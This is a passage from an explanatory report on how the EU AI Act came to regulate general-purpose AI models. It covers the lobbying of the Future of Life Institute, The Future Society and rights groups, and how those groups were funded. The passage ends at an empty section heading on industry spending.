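# Philanthropy-funded advocacy on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act negotiations

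## Why did the first draft of the AI Act leave out general-purpose AI?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It now places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI with many different uses, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. The Commission's first draft contained no such duties. Between 2021 and 2023, a few small organisations funded by private donations, most prominently the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, pressed lawmakers to add them. Large technology companies, several governments and some European start-ups lobbied against the duties.

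The first draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose AI because it regulated specific uses of AI, and a general-purpose model has no specific use until someone applies it to a task.

### The proposal of April 2021

Work on the draft began in 2018, when the European Commission set up an expert group of 52 members. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document that proposed judging AI applications by their sector and intended use. A public consultation on the paper drew 1,215 responses, 352 of them from companies and business associations. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft, most respondents preferred rules graded by risk to blanket regulation of all AI. The Commission then compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems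 and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, partly because it argued that limiting the requirements to dangerous uses would keep compliance costs low and let AI spread freely elsewhere.

The memorandum lists three levels of risk. Most commentators count four because they split the lowest level in two, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) does the same. The draft banned practices at the highest level, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies could sell high-risk systems, the next level down, only if the systems met a long set of requirements. Chatbots, deepfake generators and a few other systems counted as limited risk, and people had to be told that they were dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Everything else, such as spam filters, counted as minimal risk and carried no specific obligations.

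A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed an outside inspection under EU law. It also counted if its intended use appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Classification therefore depended mainly on a system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's draft, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), defined this as the use intended by the provider, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. (The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.) So the provider's own paperwork largely determined whether the strict rules applied. The Commission could add systems to Annex III later, but only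 if they were meant for use in one of the eight areas.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the Act's requirements. For most systems listed in Annex III, the provider did this check itself. It then declared that the system complied, attached the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and entered the system in a public EU database. Outside bodies assessed only products that already needed their approval and some biometric identification systems.

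EU product safety law ordinarily works this way. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate it with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. This works because the manufacturer knows what the fabric will be used for.

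### A language model inside a recruitment tool

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it without specifying a use. A software firm buys access and builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. An employer then licenses the tool.

Screening job applications is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk under the April 2021 text. The software firm is the tool's provider and has nearly all the duties. It must manage risks throughout the tool's life and reduce them as far as possible through design. The data used to develop the tool must be relevant, representative, free of errors, complete, and suited to the people it will assess, and the firm must check the data for bias. The firm must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and a means of human oversight, reach a suitable level of accuracy, and carry out the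 conformity assessment. The employer, called the "user" in the draft and the "deployer" in the final law, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs, and stop using the tool if it causes a serious incident. The developer of the language model has no duties under these rules, because its model has no intended purpose on the list.

Much of what the software firm must document, however, happened before it got involved. It did not choose the training data and may never see them. Boine and Rolnick point out that the buyer would need access to the datasets, to judge whether they represent the population concerned, and detailed information about the model, to write the technical documentation. In most cases it would also have to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data from the specific task. No article in the draft's chapter on provider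 and user duties obliged the developer to help. A large customer might get the information by contract, but a small firm has little bargaining power. The final law does require model developers to supply documentation to firms that build on their models, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Boine and Rolnick thought few buyers had the means to comply with the draft, least of all the local public bodies that would run many of these systems. They expected some buyers to ignore the rules and others to keep general-purpose AI out of high-risk work altogether.

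Moving the same duties to the developer would not have solved the problem, because the requirements depend on how the model is used. For example, nobody can show that training data represent a given group of job applicants without knowing that the model will rank job applicants. Boine and Rolnick, who favour regulating these models, concede that a developer could not have met the high-risk requirements in advance for every possible use. Technology companies later emphasised the same difficulty.

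The draft was even less clear about an employer that skipped the software firm and pasted applications straight into the general model. Under one article, a customer that changed a system's intended purpose became a provider, but the article covered only systems that were already high-risk, and the general model was not. Boine and Rolnick hold that such an employer would breach the Act. The wording leaves room for doubt, because the heaviest duties fall on a provider and it is not obvious that the employer has developed anything.

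Engler and Renda (2022), writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, attributed this gap to a linear view of the industry, in which one company puts a system on the market and is responsible for it. They described seven arrangements between developers, intermediaries and users.

Recruitment is at least listed in Annex III, but other harms from general-purpose models have no connection to any listed use. Boine and Rolnick give two examples involving ChatGPT, which falsely accused a US radio host of embezzlement and has been used to write malware. Better data or a stricter recruitment rule would not have prevented either harm.

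### What the Commission was thinking

The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Schyns (2023). *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* also gives an estimate that the high-risk tier covered 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. The report on the Act is by Corporate Europe Observatory, a research group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The most direct evidence comes from minutes of meetings in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, which the group obtained through freedom of information requests.

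The minutes record what the Commission told governments after publishing the draft, so they are better evidence of how it defended the text than of what its drafters were thinking in 2020. Still, the remark fits the text closely. If the law regulates uses, it doesn't need to define a model that has no specific use, and whoever later gives the model a high-risk use becomes responsible.

Ignorance of the technology is a weaker explanation. OpenAI released GPT-3, a leading language model with no fixed purpose, in June 2020, four months after the White Paper but ten months before the draft. Boine and Rolnick attribute the omission to path dependence: the White Paper had fixed the approach, and the Commission kept to it. They add that the White Paper grew out of the debates of the late 2010s, above all the one about COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend.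 In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Such cases made it natural to think of AI as statistical software that does harm when someone feeds it bad data and uses it for a sensitive decision. Bias in predicting reoffending is one of the few concrete harms that the White Paper describes. This account is a reasonable inference from dates and examples.

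Schyns reports that large technology companies lobbied the Commission before the proposal, that they wanted providers to assess their own high-risk systems, and that industry representatives dominated the expert group. The lobbying on general-purpose AI that Schyns describes dates from 2022, when governments were already discussing the subject, so it does not show that anyone asked the Commission to leave these models out of the first draft.

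### How an EU law takes shape, and who can watch

Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. While it drafts, lobbyists can approach its civil servants, in this case chiefly those in the digital policy department, DG CNECT, and the commissioners' private offices. This stage is fairly well documented. The Commission published the individual consultation responses on its website and explained the options it had rejected. Private meetings are harder to trace, and Corporate Europe Observatory had to request documents to learn what Google and Microsoft had told officials.

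The proposal then goes to the Council and the European Parliament, which work on it in parallel and must both approve the same text. The Council presidency rotates among national governments every six months. The presidency chairs the talks and writes the compromise drafts, which gives it considerable influence over what the other governments discuss. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021, France in the first half of 2022 and the Czech Republic after that. Lobbyists can approach ministries in the national capitals or each country's diplomats in Brussels.

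The public sees less of the Council's negotiations than of any other stage. The first compromise draft of the AI Act, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), went from the presidency to the national delegations on 29 November 2021 marked "LIMITE", which restricts circulation. Governments also send written comments. In one set, due at the Council by 26 October 2021, a delegation warned that defining AI as software might miss systems built purely in hardware. Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and many member states keep no register of them. An EU official told Schyns that the EU cannot intervene in such contacts because they are a matter of national sovereignty.

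Parliament is more open, since anyone can read the amendments its members propose and see who signed them. A committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its report and leads the negotiations, and the other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Members then propose amendments, and by June 2022 they had proposed thousands to the AI Act. After that, the committees vote and the full Parliament adopts its position.

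The conversations behind the amendments were only partly disclosed. When Schyns wrote, only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report meetings with lobbyists, and some did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. Assistants did not have to report theirs, and one told Schyns that skilled lobbyists prefer to meet assistants and political advisers because they do the drafting.

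Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in trilogues, closed talks that produce a joint text. Lobbyists can still reach the negotiators and the governments behind them, but the public has to rely on leaks and press reports until a deal appears. Schyns argues that this secrecy favours lobbyists with money and connections. This is plausible because a lobbyist needs the current draft to suggest a useful change, and only people with contacts inside the talks are likely to have it. Both institutions then vote on the agreed text. Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Gstrein and colleagues, and the Council approved it that May.

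### Systems, models and a changing vocabulary

A model is the trained core of an AI product, and a system is the whole product, including the interface and whatever else makes the model usable. In the recruitment example, the developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is a general-purpose system built on such a model, while the recruitment tool has a single purpose, even though it may run on the same model. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) describes general-purpose models as possible building blocks for hundreds of single-purpose systems and notes that some people call them foundation models. A group at Stanford University introduced that name in August 2021, four months after the Commission's draft.

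The lawmakers changed their terms as they went along:

| Text | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | none | |
| Council, November 2021 | general-purpose AI system | a system without an intended purpose in the sense of the draft |
| Parliament, June 2023 | foundation model | a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks |
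| Parliament, June 2023 | general-purpose AI system | a system that people can use for many applications for which nobody specifically designed it |
| Final law, 2024 | general-purpose AI model | a model of significant generality that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that others can build into their own systems |
| Final law, 2024 | general-purpose AI system | a system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes |

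None of these terms means artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability at most tasks, although Boine and Rolnick note that some computer scientists had used "general-purpose AI" in that sense. Not everyone distinguished systems from models. In 2022 companies and governments argued about "general-purpose AI systems", but the dispute was mostly about the large models underlying them. Parliament called these "foundation models" a year later. The switch from systems to models was also legally useful, because a rule about models can bind the developer before anyone has decided what the model is for.

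## Which groups argued for duties on the developers of these models?

Two camps asked lawmakers to put duties on the developers of general-purpose AI. Catastrophic-risk groups, chiefly the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and The Future Society (TFS), worried mainly about very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Rights groups, such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, worried mainly about discrimination, surveillance and other harm to fundamental rights. Several research institutes and Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, made much the same case as the rights groups.

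### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that makes grants, runs educational projects and lobbies governments and the United Nations. The MIT professor Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to *Future of Life Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good). FLI took an interest in the AI Act before there was a draft, commenting on the Commission's White Paper and publishing an open letter from European AI researchers. Its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, lists both.

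The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no staff in Brussels until Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined in May 2021, a month after the Commission published its draft of the Act. On 24 June FLI joined the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that lobby its institutions. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum in January 2022, Brakel and Risto Uuk introduced themselves as the whole EU team and advertised for a third member. Uuk, the team's researcher, had earlier worked on trustworthy AI for the Commission. By late 2022 the team had three people, according to the Armenian news site NEWS.am, which was summarising a Politico report. FLI as a whole has more than 35 full-time staff, according to its own statement (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

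Brakel and Uuk told the forum that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had two priorities in Europe, to reduce the "(existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In *About us*, on its website about the Act, FLI says its first priority is to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". The wording may differ because the forum's readers already cared about existential risk and the website's readers mostly did not, though the website text also seems to be later. FLI was more specific in Germany, where lobbyists must declare what they want from each law. Its entry in the parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), lists one aim for the AI Act, to regulate general-purpose models.

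Brakel's reasons for concentrating on the Act were that no other major regulator had proposed a law on AI and that the EU's choices might influence how regulators elsewhere dealt with more powerful systems.

### The Future Society

TFS joined the Transparency Register on 11 September 2018, almost three years before FLI. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes register data, reproduces TFS's September 2024 entry in *The Future Society* (2024). The entry gives the same Boston address for the head office and the EU office. Four people worked part-time on EU policy, equivalent to two full-time jobs, and none had a lobbyist's pass to the European Parliament.

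In the entry, The Future Society (TFS) dates its focus on advanced AI to 2023, but its work on general-purpose models began earlier. When TFS published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* in September 2023, it described the proposal as the product of two years of research. The 2023 date therefore marks when TFS narrowed its programme, which had also included regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) and an annual conference on AI and the rule of law.

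Nicolas Moës, an economist who became TFS's executive director, worked on the proposal with Frank Ryan. Moës also co-wrote *The value chain of general-purpose AI*. According to SCAI's speaker profile *Nicolas MOES* (2025), he represents Belgium on the committee that writes European technical standards for AI. This role gave TFS a second way to influence the rules, because companies can rely on such standards to show they comply with the law.

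The two best-known catastrophic-risk groups were not financially independent of each other. TFS listed FLI among its main donors for 2023.

### Smaller groups with the same concern

Some smaller organisations joined the argument late, including the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank formerly called the International Center for Future Generations. It intervened near the end of 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed to leave foundation models to self-regulation. Its *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* defended Article 28b, the part of Parliament's text that put duties on the developers of these models. The think tank compared regulating only the applications to inspecting a building's rooms while ignoring its design.

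ControlAI, a campaign group, opposed the same proposal in November and December 2023 by seeking press and public attention. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among the group's achievements. ControlAI's only evidence is that the exemption failed, but many other people were also trying to defeat it.

Academics at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk took part much earlier, answering the Commission's consultation in August 2021. They welcomed the draft in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021).

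There is less evidence about two other groups. Pour Demain, a think tank, employs Jimmy Farrell to write recommendations on general-purpose AI for the EU. Farrell previously worked on the Act for the secretariat of Parliament's internal market committee, according to the OECD's profile *Jimmy Farrell*. He did that work for Parliament, so it is not evidence that Pour Demain lobbied during the negotiations. In January 2022, Uuk mentioned the Centre for the Governance of AI as one of a few organisations starting to do practical research with the long term in mind, but did not link it to any particular proposal for the Act.

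### Rights groups and research institutes

EDRi (2021), a network of digital rights organisations, also answered the Commission's consultation in August 2021. It welcomed the plan to regulate AI but doubted that the draft protected fundamental rights well enough. The following spring, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published a long critique of the draft by the law professor Lilian Edwards. *Expert opinion* (Edwards, 2022) set out four problems and four solutions, and the institute issued a briefing that recommended specific changes to lawmakers.

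This camp's most direct statement on general-purpose AI was an April 2023 policy brief by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research institute, with researchers from Mozilla, the Distributed AI Research Institute and elsewhere. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 further signatories. As the AI Now Institute summarised the argument, developers choose the data and the design, and a company that later builds a product on the model cannot undo the resulting risks. If the law regulated only the product, developers would profit from it without being responsible for it.

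The brief also criticized a loophole in the text that the national governments had agreed on, under which a developer could escape the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. The company behind the recruitment tool's language model could have added a line forbidding its use in hiring, and the software firm would again have carried the duties alone. Mozilla raised the issue again that August in an open letter, *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), which asked Parliament's negotiators not to give up duties for the original developers, the closing of the disclaimer loophole, or a broad definition.

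Private foundations also supported work in this camp. The European AI & Society Fund, for instance, commissioned the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a rights group, to write *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*, a report on enforcing the Act that includes advice for donors.

Support for regulating developers extended well beyond these two camps. In December 2023 Stanford CRFM, the university centre that had introduced the term "foundation model", surveyed the positions and found groups "across the ideological spectrum" in favour. It listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, FLI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms. Small firms had a commercial reason to agree, because duties not placed on developers might fall on them.

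### Where the camps agreed and where they differed

On 25 October 2022, FLI, TFS and eight rights groups, including EDRi, Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, sent Parliament a joint letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (Future of Life Institute, 2022). They wanted developers of general-purpose systems to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, data governance and testing, regardless of how the system was released. Companies using the system would remain responsible for human oversight and for checks specific to their own use. They argued that several hundred applications might depend on one model and inherit its faults, and that only the developer had the access and expertise to correct them.

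The harms in the letter had already occurred: extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data. The letter does not mention extinction or loss of control over AI. FLI could sign without giving up its own concerns because the same duties would address those concerns too. Uuk had made this argument on the EA Forum nine months earlier, pointing out that bias in a general model can reach every product built on it, so people who work on discrimination have their own reason to want the model regulated. FLI had also backed a statement by EDRi on bias and discrimination in the Act.

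FLI had a large part in the letter. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) names FLI as the publisher, and the definition of a general-purpose system refers to a paper by Aguirre, Uuk, Claire Boine and two others. Boine later wrote the analysis of the April 2021 draft with Rolnick. Their criticism of the draft is therefore not wholly separate from FLI's campaign, although anyone can check it against the legal text.

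The camps differed over which models deserved the most attention. TFS wanted the strictest duties to apply to about ten companies with the most capable models, which regulators could identify by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. AI Now wanted broad coverage and warned against a law that covered only chatbots and language models. These positions were compatible, since the TFS plan also had lighter duties for more than 400 providers of generative AI, but they reflected different ideas about where the danger lies. Stanford CRFM, which belonged to neither camp, proposed basing the upper tier on a model's demonstrated effect on society, for example its number of users. A cheap, mediocre model that thousands of employers used to screen applicants might fall into Stanford's upper tier but not TFS's.

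They also disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The definition that the Future of Life Institute (2023) suggested to negotiators expressly included them. Mozilla, which develops open-source software, asked for lighter duties suited to small and volunteer projects, but said it was not seeking an exemption for its own commercial products.

AI Now and Mozilla both feared that companies would satisfy the law by passing a few narrow tests. Mozilla noted that developers often write the benchmarks themselves, and it wanted experts without industry ties to help the regulator choose the tests.

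A disagreement about priorities lay behind these details. AlgorithmWatch, a rights group, takes long-term risks seriously but argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need governing. It wrote this after the Act had passed, so the paper is better evidence of how the camps see each other now than of how they got on in 2022.

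### Links to effective altruism

Many EA donors prioritize catastrophic risk from AI, and some commentators use the movement's name for the whole catastrophic-risk camp. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, divides the debate between EA and a human rights tradition. "EA" is too broad a label for the camp, because a person can fear catastrophe from AI without any connection to EA.

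The Future of Life Institute (FLI) denies in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* any affiliation with EA or with longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a moral priority, but it has documented links to the EA movement. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to EA, gave it money. Brakel and Uuk recruited on the EA Forum, where Uuk had also written about a stipend that EA Estonia, a local group, hoped would gain it committed members. These links show that FLI drew money and people from the movement, but not that anyone in the movement decided FLI's policy, which FLI says is up to its staff and board.

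In its register entry, TFS mentions no tie to EA and declares that it belongs to no network or association. The Centre for Future Generations' article, ControlAI's account of its campaign, Farrell's profile, and the statements on general-purpose AI by AI Now and Mozilla do not mention a tie either. EDRi's only documented connection to EA is indirect, through its work with FLI. AlgorithmWatch openly criticises EA, which it believes has gaps and weaknesses when applied to the social and political effects of AI.

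### How a small team lobbied

The two or three people on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) team made themselves useful by writing for people who had to produce legal text. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) arranges its recommendations by article number, and the July 2023 paper contains replacement wording, under the heading "Suggestion", that an assistant in Parliament could paste into an amendment. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German centre-right member Axel Voss, called FLI "rather pragmatic" and praised its legal and technical expertise, but found it sometimes too worried about technology.

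The team worked mainly with the EU institutions but also approached national governments. By January 2022 it had been in touch with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, among others. Uuk considered France, the Czech Republic and Sweden especially important because of their turns holding the Council presidency. FLI stated on its website that it "works closely with leading AI developers" on its policy positions.

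LobbyFacts lists six meetings between TFS and commissioners' staff up to September 2024, not counting a duplicate entry. Three of them, all about the Act, took place between 6 October and 30 November 2023, shortly before the final deal. The list leaves out contacts with lower-ranking officials, so TFS may have been active in the Commission well before then.

FLI's most widely useful product was probably its website, artificialintelligenceact.eu. FLI owns and runs the site, as its "About us" page states, although the address looks official. The authoritative text of the Act is in the EU's *Official Journal*. Visitors to the site can read the Act article by article and find analyses of it, and the Compliance Checker helps companies work out which duties apply to them. Uuk also reported on the law's progress every two weeks in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. All of this was free, and it was as useful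 to officials and company lawyers as to campaigners. It also put FLI's name and its choice of analyses in front of people who might never have opened a position paper on existential risk.

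## Who paid for the groups, and how did their money and access compare with industry's?

Donations let FLI offer its website for free. Most of FLI's funding to date has come from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI coins that it sold for roughly half a billion dollars. TFS was much poorer, with a 2023 budget of just under €2 million, nearly all of it from five donors, including FLI. That same year, technology companies and their associations declared spending €113 million on EU lobbying, though this covered all digital laws, not just the AI Act. Industry also had far more recorded meetings with senior officials and members of Parliament than did charities and campaign groups.

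### What lobbyists must declare

An organisation that joins the Transparency Register describes its aims, names the EU laws it wants to influence, and states how many people work on them and for how much of their time. Companies also declare a lobbying budget. Bodies that describe themselves as non-commercial have not had to do so since 20 September 2021, according to LobbyFacts. They instead report their total annual budget, the kinds of funding they receive, and their major contributors with the amount each gave.

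The change came five months after the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, so it applied during almost all of the negotiations. As a result, the public can look up what Google declares for lobbying on all subjects combined, while for TFS it can look up the funders but not how much the group spent on lobbying, either in total or on the AI Act.

Entries also give only a contributor's name and an amount. If the money came through a holding company, or through a charity that manages other people's donations, the entry shows the company or charity but not where the money originally came from.

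### The Future Society's five donors

TFS's entry for the 2023 financial year gives a total budget of €1,990,992 and names five contributors:

| Contributor | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |
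| Rest of the budget | €69,992 | 3.5% |

The largest contributor, DALHAP Investments Limited, is the hardest to identify. TFS's entry does not give its owner, its country or the purpose of its €750,000. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a Californian charity, contributed €377,000. It runs donor-advised funds, in which a donor pays money into an account at the charity and later recommends which organisations should receive grants. Because the charity makes the payments, the records usually name only the charity. TFS's entry does not show whether the €377,000 came from such an account, or whose account it was. DALHAP and the community foundation together supplied 57 per cent of TFS's budget, and the people behind that money remain unidentified.

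FLI's grant covered nearly a fifth of TFS's budget in 2023, the year of the political agreement. Other donors covered the rest, and TFS's research on general-purpose models began before that year, so the grant does not mean that TFS merely spoke for FLI. Still, an official who heard similar arguments from both was hearing from two connected organisations. The official could not have learned this from TFS's 2023 figures during the negotiations, because an entry covers a closed financial year and TFS could file those figures only after the agreement.

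TFS states in the entry that sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, together provide about 10 to 12.5 per cent of its yearly revenue, but the five contributors account for all but 3.5 per cent of the 2023 budget. Perhaps one of the five was also a sponsor, or the percentage describes a typical year and not 2023. The discrepancy matters a little because TFS says its usual sponsors include companies and law firms, which the entry does not name.

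### Half a billion dollars in dog-themed coins

More is known about who the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) early donors were than about how much each gave. According to FLI's *Finances* page, Elon Musk provided the seed money for its first research grants programme shortly after FLI began in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, a board member from the start, has also donated. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for general support in March 2016. The EA Forum lists $1.9 million in total support from Open Philanthropy, as well as money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker.

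US tax filings published by ProPublica show that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received between $2.1 million and $3.3 million in contributions each year from 2015 to 2019. Contributions fell to under $0.5 million in 2020, then rose to $670.5 million in 2021.

The jump came from Buterin's gift of a large holding of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency. TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, a summary of a report by the news site The Block, gives his account. He expected FLI to raise between $10 million and $25 million because the coin had few buyers, but it raised about $500 million. He later criticised FLI's turn to political advocacy. The 2021 tax filing fits this account reasonably well. It records a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets, which suggests that FLI entered the coins at their value on arrival and sold them for less.

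The money did not stay in FLI's accounts for long:

| Year | Contributions received | Total spending, including grants | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
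| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 explain the fall. In 2022 FLI gave $372.7 million to other charities and lost $150.8 million on its investments. It therefore held little of the half-billion-dollar gift during the final year of negotiations, although people often connect that gift with its work on the AI Act. FLI covered most of its 2023 spending by selling its remaining investments and some that a donor gave it that year.

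A large part of the money appears to have moved to the Lightcone Foundation, which was founded in Nevada in 2022 under the same leadership. Its first US tax return, republished on the website Siviq, lists four directors, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, all of whom also sat on FLI's board. Lightcone received $162.6 million from related organisations that year and still had $147.7 million at the end of it. The public copy of the return hides the contributors' names, but FLI was very probably the source, because the return lists it as a related organisation and it was giving away hundreds of millions at the time.

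Lightcone's only grant in 2022 put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which appears among TFS's donors a year later. Neither record shows that FLI's leaders were funding TFS through two channels. The community foundation manages accounts for many donors, and TFS's €377,000 could have come from any of them.

FLI's direct grant to TFS is easier to trace. In 2023 FLI funded itself mainly from its investments, which came mostly from the 2021 gift, so some of TFS's budget probably came from that gift too. The grant was about 4 per cent of what FLI gave to other charities that year.

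### "Limited fundraising" and $45 million

Two public statements about FLI's income in 2025 seem to contradict each other. On its finances page, FLI calls its fundraising that year "limited" and says that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending. But FLI's June 2026 entry in the German lobbying register lists an unrestricted gift of about €38.46 million from the Lightcone Foundation, out of total gifts of about €38.49 million. Germany requires lobbyists to name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total donations they receive.

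The accounts that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) attached to the entry reconcile the two. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show contributions of $45,234,659, of which Lightcone gave $45,197,838, the German figure in dollars. The auditors note that a single donor provided 99 per cent of revenue, and they list Lightcone as a related party because FLI's executive director sits on its board. FLI spent $46.2 million that year, but its own net assets were only about $5 million at the start and fell by less than $1 million. The endowment on the finances page must therefore be Lightcone's, not FLI's.

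The Future of Life Institute's funding looks the same in the previous year, 2024. An older version of its *Finances* page listed $85,000 in income from individual and new donors and attributed the rest to the endowment. The institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show $21.1 million in contributions, all but about $87,000 of it in donated investments. The German entry again names Lightcone as the donor, with about €20.2 million.

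FLI's description is fair in substance, since it raised hardly any new money and relied on an old gift. But its finances page does not mention the separate foundation that owns the endowment and counts as a donor in the audited accounts. FLI did disclose all of this, but in a German register that few people in Brussels have reason to read.

FLI says that Buterin's gift was unconditional and that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It refuses money from governments, Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. An endowment makes these promises easier to keep, because a donor who has already given the money cannot threaten to withhold it. It also means that FLI's leaders depend on hardly anyone outside their own circle for income. Among the donors, only Tallinn takes part in decisions, as one of five directors. On its older finances page, FLI named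 him as the one donor who did influence its positions. On the newer page, it stresses that he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

Little of this money went to lobbying in Europe. FLI says it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including a consultancy, or about 3 per cent of its total spending that year. In Germany it declared lobbying costs of between €40,001 and €50,000 for 2024 and the equivalent of 0.08 full-time staff, or about a month of one person's work. For 2025 it declared no German lobbying costs or staff time, although its register entry still names three people who lobby on its behalf.

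Only an upper limit is known for FLI's spending on its Brussels team during the negotiations. FLI's programmes worldwide, excluding grants and administration, cost $5.1 million in 2022 and $6.1 million in 2023, and a team of three can have accounted for only part of that. Given what it had raised in the years before 2020, FLI could probably have paid for a team that small without Buterin's gift, but the gift meant it did not have to raise money while it lobbied.

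### Who investigated whom

In 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory published two reports on industry lobbying over the AI Act. The first, by Schyns, came out in February, and the second, *Byte by byte*, came out in November, during the last weeks of negotiation. Neither examines who paid for FLI or TFS, although the second remarks that talk of existential risk was useful to Big Tech. *Byte by byte* also uses TFS as a source, quoting its description of the risks of advanced models and its estimate of how many companies would fall into the strictest tier.

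This is unsurprising, since the organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying and works closely with public interest groups. No other lobbying watchdog appears to have published a study of the money behind the catastrophic-risk groups in the AI Act negotiations either. Details of their funding came out piecemeal, through the EU and German registers, American tax filings, FLI's own website, and journalists. Politico reported on FLI and its backers in November 2022, a month before the Council adopted its position.

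The evidence about industry and the evidence about the groups therefore come from different kinds of sources. A watchdog critical of industry requested internal documents and counted companies' meetings one by one. Its reports detail whom Google met but do not mention that FLI had funded TFS. Most of the public information about FLI and TFS comes from their own declarations, and nobody has given their correspondence similar scrutiny.

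### What industry spent

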